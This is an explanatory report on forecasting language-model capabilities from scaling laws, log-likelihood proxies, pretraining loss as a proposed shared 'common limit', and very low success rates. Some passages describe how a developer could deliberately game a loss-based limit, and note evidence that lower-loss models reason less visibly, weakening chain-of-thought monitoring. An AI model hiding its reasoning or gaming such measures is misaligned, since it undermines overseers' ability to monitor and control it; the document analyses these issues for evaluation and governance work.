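*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this method to forecast the score of its largest Llama 3 model on the ARC Challenge benchmark. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>22</sup> operations and used them to fit the line relating training compute to the log-likelihood of the correct answer. To fit the curve relating log-likelihood to accuracy, it added the older and stronger Llama 2 models. The final model took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, 3,800 times as many as the largest model used to fit the line, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This is an impressive extrapolation, but the paper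 shows it for only one benchmark. The curve can account for the effect of wrong answers if their probabilities behave in the new model much as they did in the old ones, and one success can't establish that this will hold for other tests.

The Llama 2 models mattered because weak models can't show where the curve starts to climb. If the curve for a four-option test has a midpoint of 1.0 and a steepness of 8, models with negative log-likelihoods of 1.8, 1.7, 1.6 and 1.5 would score 25.1%, 25.3%, 25.6% and 26.3%. On a real test, all four would look like guessing, and a wide range of curves would fit their scores. Once a model is on the steep part, small errors in the line become large errors in the accuracy forecast. A model at 1.0 would score 62%, but the forecast would be 48% or 77% if the line were off by 0.1 in either direction. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that the fitted curve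 is sensitive to the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure.

A developer behind the frontier can use stronger models from elsewhere to fit the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Will Held did this to forecast a benchmark score for the largest of the Delphi models, a series of open models of increasing size, when the others in the series all scored at chance. But a warning would be most valuable when a developer's next model would be the first in the world to have some dangerous ability, and in that case there are no stronger models to borrow.

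### Tasks that stay at chance

How often do abilities stay flat for a long time before they rise? Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved steadily as pretraining loss fell. On the other four, every model stayed near chance until its loss reached about 2.2, and scores then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A model's size made little difference once its loss was known. (The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and this way of splitting it into tokens.)

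Du and colleagues still found the turning point when they replaced accuracy on the two exam benchmarks with the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score started improving earlier, but this was misleading. A model that puts 0.7 on one of four options at random and 0.1 on each of the others gets an average Brier score of 1.02. A model that puts 0.25 on every option gets a better score, 0.75, although it knows no more about the subject. The early improvement never took the score below 0.75, so it may reflect nothing more than a loss of unjustified confidence.

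This seems to conflict with the steady log-likelihoods that Schaeffer's group found. The form of the answer may explain the difference. If the answer is a letter from A to D, a model that has learned only the format gives each letter a probability of about 0.25, a log-likelihood of −1.39, and stays there until it can tell the options apart. The log-likelihood of an answer written out in full can rise long before that. This explanation is a guess, but it gives evaluators a reason to score the wording of an answer as well as its letter, which takes little extra work.

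Another way to get a steadier forecast is to average over many tasks. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and related their average error on 17 tasks to their loss *L* on general text:

$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

with *ε*, *k* and *γ* fitted to the data. For their largest models, the predicted average was within 0.05% to 2.94% of the true error, depending on the training text. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a described situation, they were off by 26% to 82%. The average also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, one of the errors rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

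Averaging improves forecasts by hiding the surprises on individual tasks that a safety evaluator is looking for. If one task out of 17 jumps from 0% to 60%, the average rises by only 3.5 points. The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection from a list of 46, because the researchers kept only those on which a small model had already beaten chance by at least ten points.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were noisy, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Changes to the experimental set-up could also change the results. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training corpus looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured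 it on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA improved smoothly in one research group's experiments and irregularly in another's, which had used fewer answer options.

These failures concern loss on general text, so they don't directly show that answer log-likelihoods fail as often. The 39% also comes from fairly small models and one collection of tasks, so it's a poor estimate of how often a forecast for a frontier model would succeed. Still, the results from Lourie and colleagues are a good reason to check each task separately before trusting a trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reaches a similar view of the wider literature, concluding that carefully chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

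### Newer ways to forecast

Researchers have since tried to repair the two-step method or do without it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) drops the middle quantity and fits the logarithm of accuracy directly to training computation. The logarithm of accuracy follows a power law when the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. This removes one source of error, but the method needs models that already score above chance. *Item Response Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted S-curve with a statistical model from educational testing. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate from a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for a fitted logistic curve. Because the network learns from how accuracy rose on earlier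 tasks, it may do worse on an ability no model has yet shown.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also score a reference text, but use a whole worked solution instead of a final answer. They feed a solution from a stronger model to the model under test and record 80 statistics, such as how often its top guess matches the next token, with extra weight on rare tokens. The extra weight makes sense because most tokens in a solution are connecting words that any model can predict. They predicted how 18 reasoning models would rank on six hard benchmarks and compared the predictions with the true rankings, using a correlation that is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. A combination of the statistics reached 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. Loss on general text reached 0.36, and a weighted likelihood of the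 solution only 0.33.

In a separate test, Patel and colleagues used early checkpoints of one model to predict its accuracy after about 18 times as much training. Their average error was less than half that of forecasts based on loss or on computation, although their method was the best of the three on only five of the ten tasks. The tasks were ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the method can forecast harder abilities.

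Van Adrichem's group take a different approach, which is to make the test easier until weak models can pass some of it. They show the model part of a correct solution, with the final answer removed, and vary how much they reveal. A single formula then covers both the size of the model and the amount of help:

$$\text{Acc}(C,H) = \max\left(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

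*C* is the logarithm of the model's size or training computation, *H* is the amount of help, *σ* is the standard S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Even small models score above zero with enough help, so the forecaster can see how the curve bends before any model succeeds without help.

Across several model families and three benchmarks, forecasting from hints had a median error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an S-curve fitted to unaided scores. For one family, the S-curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the forecast from hints was off by 3 points. In a variant where a stronger model helped choose each token, the average error on the Delphi models was 10.2 points with only the original training runs. Averaging over repeated runs for most model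 sizes reduced it to 3.3 points, but few developers would want to pay for the repeats.

van Adrichem and colleagues also tested plain log-likelihood, with discouraging results. They took seven models with almost equal scores near zero on AIME, a US mathematics competition, and ranked them by the likelihood they gave to reference solutions. Agreement with the true order was 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For seven models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it was −0.05. This was a demanding test, since the models differed very little in ability and came from different families. Log-likelihood may still follow one developer's models over a wide range of sizes. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that, among weak models from different developers, the one with the higher likelihood is closer to solving the problem.

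### Questions about hazardous knowledge

None of these experiments used a test of hazardous knowledge, so any lesson for such tests is an inference. A multiple-choice question about growing a pathogen is scored the same way as one about school science, so the wrong answers should make its accuracy hard to forecast too. The problem might be worse, because experts who write such tests try to make the wrong options plausible. Evaluators can record the log-likelihood of every option with almost no extra computation, since software that scores multiple-choice tests by likelihood already calculates it. A steady rise in the log-likelihood of the correct options while accuracy is still near chance would be a reason to test more often and more thoroughly, but it wouldn't be enough to predict when accuracy will rise.

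This measure is harder to interpret for hazardous topics than for school science. A trend fitted to earlier models depends on the next one learning from similar text. If a developer removes papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data, the probability of the correct answers may fall while the model improves at everything else. Training a model to refuse can also lower the probability of a harmful answer without removing the underlying knowledge, so evaluators should measure it before that training or on a version that doesn't refuse. Leaked questions have the opposite effect, because a model that has memorised a hazard test looks more knowledgeable than it is. Schaeffer's group suspected that benchmark questions had got into INCITE's training text.

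For models that reason before answering, the probability they assign to the correct answer immediately after the question may also be a poor guide to what they would answer after several pages of reasoning. Scoring the probability of a full worked solution is a better match, but it requires someone to write correct instructions for the dangerous task and keep them secure.

Log-likelihood works best when the answer has only one good wording, as with the name of an enzyme. Suppose a weaker model gives the reference wording of an explanation a probability of 0.10 and every other correct version a probability of zero. A stronger model gives 0.05 to each of ten equally good versions, including the reference. Its chance of explaining correctly is five times as high, but its log-likelihood on the reference falls from −2.30 to −3.00. People could write a laboratory protocol in thousands of acceptable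 ways, so this effect could hide a real improvement on that kind of task.

### Tasks with no single right text

The problem is worse for agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Two successful attacks on the same network may share hardly any commands, and each command depends on the output of the previous one. The probability of any particular successful run is tiny for every model, and differences between models in that probability may mostly reflect style.

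In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) partly solved this problem for programming. They wanted to predict which base models (models that have only been pretrained) would become good coding agents after further training. Base models can rarely operate the tools, so they score near zero on ordinary agent tests. The researchers replayed successful runs by stronger agents, running the task's own software tests after each code change to find the decisive step, which was the change that first made the tests pass. They then gave each base model everything before that step and measured the probability it assigned to the decisive action, in bits per byte.

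Across ten base models, the proxy's rank correlation with later performance on a standard software-repair benchmark was 0.964. Averaging over every step of the run gave 0.915, but with only ten models, that difference amounts to a few places in the ranking. HumanEval, a common test of writing short functions, had a correlation of −0.394 with the same results, so using a poorly chosen proxy can be worse than using none.

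Likelihood alone doesn't show whether an action works, because changing one character can break a correct repair while barely affecting its probability. Yu and colleagues therefore also had each base model write its own continuation from just before the decisive step, and gave credit for any that passed the tests. With 16 attempts per task, the correlation was 0.988. This version needs a reliable check of success instead of a single correct text, and such a check is easier to get from a simulated network attack than from a biology experiment.

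An evaluator could try the same thing with a simulated cyberattack. One reason is cost. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a full run of AISI's network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, while scoring a recorded action takes one pass through the text. But the method needs a successful run to replay. If no model has completed the attack, human experts have to carry it out and record it. The method also starts each model from a position that somebody else reached, so a model could score well on the last step of "The Last Ones" and still be unable to reach that step on its own.

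## Using pretraining loss as a warning line

Someone has to supply an answer or a command before a developer can score its likelihood. Measuring pretraining loss requires only a large sample of writing or code that the model hasn't seen, so a developer can do it for every model it trains. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss as a shared warning line.

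### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that other techniques mainly harness the result. If so, surprising new abilities should come mainly from better prediction, and a falling loss should give advance warning of them. Loss also stays useful for longer than benchmarks do. GPT-4 came close to full marks on the tests of GPT-3's day, and today's tests would reveal almost nothing about GPT-3, but researchers can measure the loss of both models on the same text.

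Pachocki wants leading developers to agree on how to evaluate much stronger models, how to attack the safety arguments for them and what to publish. He also wants "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, which no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He doesn't propose a value for the limit, a penalty for crossing it or anyone to check the measurements.

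He acknowledges four problems with the metric, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Companies' losses are hard to compare, a loss value isn't tied to the evaluations that developers act on, it leaves out progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go.

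### The curve and its bend

OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the values on Pachocki's chart and the abilities he wrote beside some of them:

| Date | Model | Loss | Ability marked on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
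| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | Does better if it thinks before answering |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | |
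| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 | |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. He bases this on OpenAI's internal attempts to solve open mathematics problems with AI, in which breakthroughs came one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks a similar run of advances could happen in research on pretraining itself, perhaps as early as 2027.

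A model might reach that range much sooner than the older trend suggested. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fit two straight lines to the 13 published points, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the end of 2025, extending the old trend from GPT-5.2 would have put a loss of 0.70 about eight and a half years away. Extending the new trend from GPT-6.2 Astra gives less than five months, and extending it from the internal model gives about eleven weeks.

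The new slope is far less certain than it looks from the 7.1 figure, since it is based on only about five points over nine months. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work. METR also found no matching break at that time in its own capability index or the one from the research group Epoch AI. When Anthropic published its loss curve in December, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The change may look clearer for OpenAI partly because its loss was almost flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling.

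Whether the bend will last depends on its cause. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the obvious explanation is a backlog. On this account, OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied its accumulated research and unused computing power almost all at once. Pachocki likewise attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part of it to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The fall in loss should slow once the backlog is used up, but it might not if AI systems increasingly improve pretraining themselves.

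Pachocki's chart also plots loss against calendar time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would love to see loss plotted against training computation. That would help forecasters a good deal, because a developer knows how much computation its next model will use, while a trend fitted to release dates also depends on budgets, delays and decisions about what to release.

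### Why two companies' losses don't compare

A model's loss per token depends on how its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, divides the test text. Suppose two models predict a 4,000-byte file equally well, each with a total negative log-likelihood of 800. One tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200. The first model has a loss of 0.80 and the second a loss of 0.67, so the second seems to have passed through Pachocki's range, although it predicts the file no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token directly would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

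People at OpenAI replied that it's easy to adjust for this, and they are right about the arithmetic, since both models in the example score 0.29 bits per byte. Differences in the test text are harder to adjust for, because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and some code is more predictable than other code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's reply, says that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Even comparing slopes requires care if the losses aren't adjusted for tokens, because a tokenizer that produces 20% more tokens makes every fall in loss look a sixth smaller.

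Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to stay secret or consist of new text, because a model that had trained on it would get a low loss and set off a false alarm.

OpenAI's own series is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and so tends to produce fewer tokens, which would raise the loss per token and hide some progress in the flat stretch of the curve. OpenAI also admits that its test sample is small. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, because the test consists of code and recent models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz doubts this, and open models provide some evidence for his view,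 since their losses on code, web text and other material rise and fall together.

Another problem is that the loss floor, the *E* in a scaling law, is unknown. Loss fell by 0.029 from GPT-6.2 Astra to the internal model. That is 26% of the loss that better training could still remove if the floor is 0.65, but only 6% if it is 0.30. Developers therefore can't check whether equal falls in loss represent equal improvements, which makes it hard to decide how wide a safety buffer should be.

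### What loss leaves out

The most important reply came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes OpenAI's openness, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and calls loss an "excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses reinforcement learning, companies can manipulate it, and it might push them towards riskier training.

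Reinforcement learning is the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. Developers measure pretraining loss on the model as it was before that stage, so nothing the model learns there can change the number. Kaplan supports his point with models that have almost the same loss and very different scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's own scores, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, provide a check on Anthropic's:

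| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss on OpenAI's curve, but o1's Epoch AI score is 14 or 15 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so this gap equals around ten months of progress with no change in loss. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for a warning line, because it had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was clearly the weaker model. These gaps are larger than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores. Anthropic's models show a milder version of the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

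The curve as a whole also did not show a major acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) traces this speed-up to OpenAI's models. Yet OpenAI's loss, excluding GPT-4.5, only went from 0.909 to 0.902 between November 2023 and April 2025. Someone watching only the loss would have seen little sign that OpenAI was pulling ahead.

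In 2026 the opposite mismatch appeared, as loss fell steeply but the indexes showed no visible break. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered a possible explanation in December. They think benchmark scores depend on two abilities that vary between models: predicting text and using a long series of output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem. Models could have become better at using tokens in 2024, which would have raised scores while loss stayed flat. In 2026 the indexes could have stayed steady because prediction improved faster while the use of tokens improved more slowly. The researchers present this only as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

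How much progress would a line drawn at a fixed loss fail to register? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on Epoch AI's index to its loss *L*, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and its release date *t*:

$$\text{Index} = a - b\,L + c\,t$$

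The constant *c* is the yearly improvement among models with the same loss. Its estimated value is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%).

Ivanov concludes that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. Companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into whatever it doesn't cover, so the real slowdown might be smaller. This also means that a warning line based on loss goes out of date. Two years after a developer chose the line, a model with exactly that loss would score about 14 points higher than the models the developer had in mind, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

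### Keeping the number high

When pretraining loss is the warning line, a developer with something to gain would want its model to look worse at prediction than it is, whereas with most tests people worry that developers will inflate the score. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite loss on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable.

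A much subtler version would also work. Suppose a developer trains its model to give a probability of 10<sup>−50</sup> to some harmless token that makes up one in a thousand tokens of the test. Each occurrence adds about 115 to the total loss, which raises the average by 0.115. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would then rise from 0.761 to 0.876, the same as GPT-4.5's. An auditor who could see the loss on each token would find this trick immediately, but would miss it if the company reported only the average.

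Other changes are harder to judge. Kaplan objects that companies can shift the measured loss by changing how they set up training and format the test. Larsen and colleagues ask how an auditor should judge a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once, or adopts an unusual tokenizer, for reasons that may be good. They would want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to see whether hidden ability comes back. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. That seems right for accidental gaming, but much less so for deliberate sabotage of a known test set.

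A limit could also make matters worse even if everyone obeyed it. Kaplan argues that companies unable to lower their loss would rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. But draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with a lower loss can reliably do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. OpenAI's researchers reported the same relationship in November. Which kind of training a limit should discourage therefore depends on whether badly chosen rewards or hidden reasoning is the greater risk, and neither side has compared the two.

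Larsen and colleagues are more worried that companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If someone then stole the methods, or if a company broke the limit, capabilities could jump quickly, reducing the lead time the limit had provided. They also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

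They still support the proposal, though they prefer other ways to slow down AI development. They argue that even a temporary delay is useful, that blatant gaming would probably be discovered, and that a first shared standard could be amended. This is a reasonable case for slowing development, but it depends on their view that development should slow down now, whatever the loss is. It doesn't show that 0.70 is the right loss for a warning line.

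Kaplan would track overall capability alongside the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He offers to share data with OpenAI and others and concedes the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial.

### Which ability arrives at which loss

Pachocki's chart marks conversation at a loss of 0.986, useful programming at 0.871 and expert hacking at 0.828. Pachocki added these labels after the models existed, so a developer in 2023 with a perfect forecast of the loss would not have known that 0.828 meant expert hacking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis".

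The labels don't even fit the rest of the chart very well. GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 a year before the models marked as useful programmers reached 0.871, and that small difference can't plausibly explain the change. In the year between, developers worked on reasoning and software tools. The mathematics label has a similar weakness. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, but the solution took about 10,000 agents working together. Measuring one model's next-token predictions could not have shown how much that many agents would achieve.

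Loss and accuracy are likely to be only loosely connected, because loss also depends on how confident a model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that choosing the model with the lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one. On a test with two options per question, a model that always assigns the right option a probability of 0.51 answers everything correctly and has a loss of 0.67. A model that assigns the right option 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.10 on the tenth gets one answer in ten wrong, but its loss is 0.24.

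Yudkowsky's "nobody" is slightly too strong, since some people did try to derive abilities from loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a method that Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed the year before. It asks how much text a judge must read to tell a model's writing from a person's. If the model's loss is *L* and the floor is *E*, a judge who wants odds of *K* to 1 needs about

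$$n \approx \frac{\ln K}{L - E}$$

tokens. For odds of 100 to 1, a model 0.05 above the floor gives itself away after about 92 tokens, and one 0.005 above it after about 920. Liu calculated that a model able to keep this up for a whole science paper would cost around 200 years of world economic output. OpenAI's models were solving major open problems less than three years later. The method required a perfect imitation of human writing, which turned out to be a poor guide to when AI could do useful science, and it also needs the floor that nobody knows.

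The best answer to Yudkowsky concedes that loss can't predict when particular abilities will appear, but still uses it as a warning. Pachocki writes that he doesn't know which abilities will appear and that "we may not be testing for them today". Even without knowing what to expect, a developer can test a model more often and more widely, restrict access to it and postpone its release as it nears a loss that no earlier model has reached. The ability to work without visible reasoning does seem to follow loss closely, and it bears directly on Pachocki's condition that monitoring must improve before anyone goes further. Loss is therefore a much better trigger for a limit on models that can't be monitored than for one on models with dangerous hacking abilities.

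Even with this answer, loss doesn't warn of any particular harm. Companies set capability thresholds for specific abilities, each with its own safeguards, and a developer can't tell from a loss of 0.70 which ability to prepare for first. The forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is also hard to prove wrong, because almost any impressive result would count as a transformative capability.

Research under controlled conditions gives some hope of doing better. Du and colleagues found that models of very different sizes began to pass certain exams at the same loss, but those models shared the same training text and tokenizer and weren't trained with reinforcement learning. A developer could test whether something similar holds for frontier models by predicting in writing, before it trains a model to a loss of 0.70, which of its dangerous-capability evaluations the model will pass and by how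 much. OpenAI's internal model was 0.032 away from that loss in November 2026.

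## Measuring success rates too small to see in a few runs

Pretraining loss falls steadily, but nobody knows which abilities a further drop will bring. An evaluator worried about a particular task can keep the task and its pass-or-fail scoring but run it many more times. If one model succeeds once in 50,000 attempts and the next succeeds once in 5,000, the ability is improving, even though both models would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test.

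### What a score of zero rules out

If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10 runs with no successes, the true rate could still be 26%. After 100 it could be 3%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. The shortcut 3/*n* gives 30% for 10 runs, which is slightly too high, but it is very accurate for 100 and 3,000. The 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded.

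Ten runs is a realistic number for an expensive test. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished its simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 26%, barely below the 30% observed for Mythos Preview. If two equally good models make ten attempts each and succeed three times in total, all three successes will belong to the second model about one time in ten. A change from 0 to 3 out of 10 is only modest evidence of progress, and evaluators need the step counts from the same runs to support it.

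### Success within *k* attempts

Researchers usually report repeated attempts as pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. For a single task with success rate *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The obvious way to estimate it is to put the observed success rate into that formula, but *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that this gives consistently low answers. Its alternative takes *n* samples, of which *c* succeed, and asks what share of all possible groups of *k* samples contains no success:

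$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With one success in ten samples, the formula gives 50% for pass@5, since half of all groups of five include the successful sample. The obvious method, which calculates 1 − (1 − 0.1)^5, gives 41%. Evaluators average the formula's estimate over all the tasks in a benchmark.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it only works when *k* is no larger than *n*. If no sample succeeds, it gives zero for every *k*, even if more sampling would have found successes.

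### Why the logarithm moves first

The formula from the discussion of scoring rules, in which a model must get many tokens right in a row, implies that the negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks as a power law in model size. If each generation is larger than the last by the same factor, the negative logarithm falls by the same percentage each time. Here it falls by a fifth:

| Generation | True success rate | Negative logarithm | Chance that 100 runs all fail | Runs needed for 10 successes on average |
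|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 11.5 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 9.2 | 99% | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.06% | 7.4 | 94% | 16,000 |
| 4 | 0.28% | 5.9 | 76% | 3,600 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.7 | 41% | 1,100 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 3.8 | 10% | 430 |

All six generations would sit close to the bottom of a graph running from 0% to 100%, but the success rate has risen 2,300-fold. Someone who knew the logarithms of the first three rates could have predicted the next three. Measuring rates this small takes many runs, as the last column shows. The first generation needs a million runs to produce ten successes, and ten successes are enough to estimate a rate only to within about a third.

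### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often it would pass problems from HumanEval, the test of writing short functions. The predictions extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation *C*, using the formula

$$-\,\text{mean}\big(\log(\text{pass rate})\big) = \alpha\,C^{-\beta}$$

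where the mean is over problems, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. Averaging the logarithms gives hard problems much more weight than averaging the rates. If a model passes one problem half the time and another once in 10,000 attempts, its average pass rate is 25%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 0.7%.

It also means that one problem with no successes makes the calculation impossible, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of samples. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report's graph shows the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group.

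This was a real forecast across a thousandfold gap in computation, and such forecasts are still rare. But the 15 problems it left out are the ones most like a dangerous ability that no small model has yet shown. OpenAI wrote that very low pass rates on those problems are "difficult or impossible to estimate".

### Sampling until something works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate very low success rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until *r* of them are correct, then estimates the success rate as *r* divided by the number of samples. Easy questions need only a few samples, so most of the computation goes to the hard ones. They set *r* to 1 or 2 and took at most 10,000 samples per question on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tests.

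Stopping at the first success tends to overestimate the success rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of runs, averages about 0.7%, because a few lucky early successes produce very high estimates. An evaluator can avoid this bias by waiting for *r* successes, with *r* at least 2, and using (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1).

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on computer code and one on code and other text, each with seven sizes from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the six smaller models and predicted the success rate of the largest, first with one curve for the whole test and then with a separate curve for each question:

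| Test (training text) | True rate | One curve for the test | A curve for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

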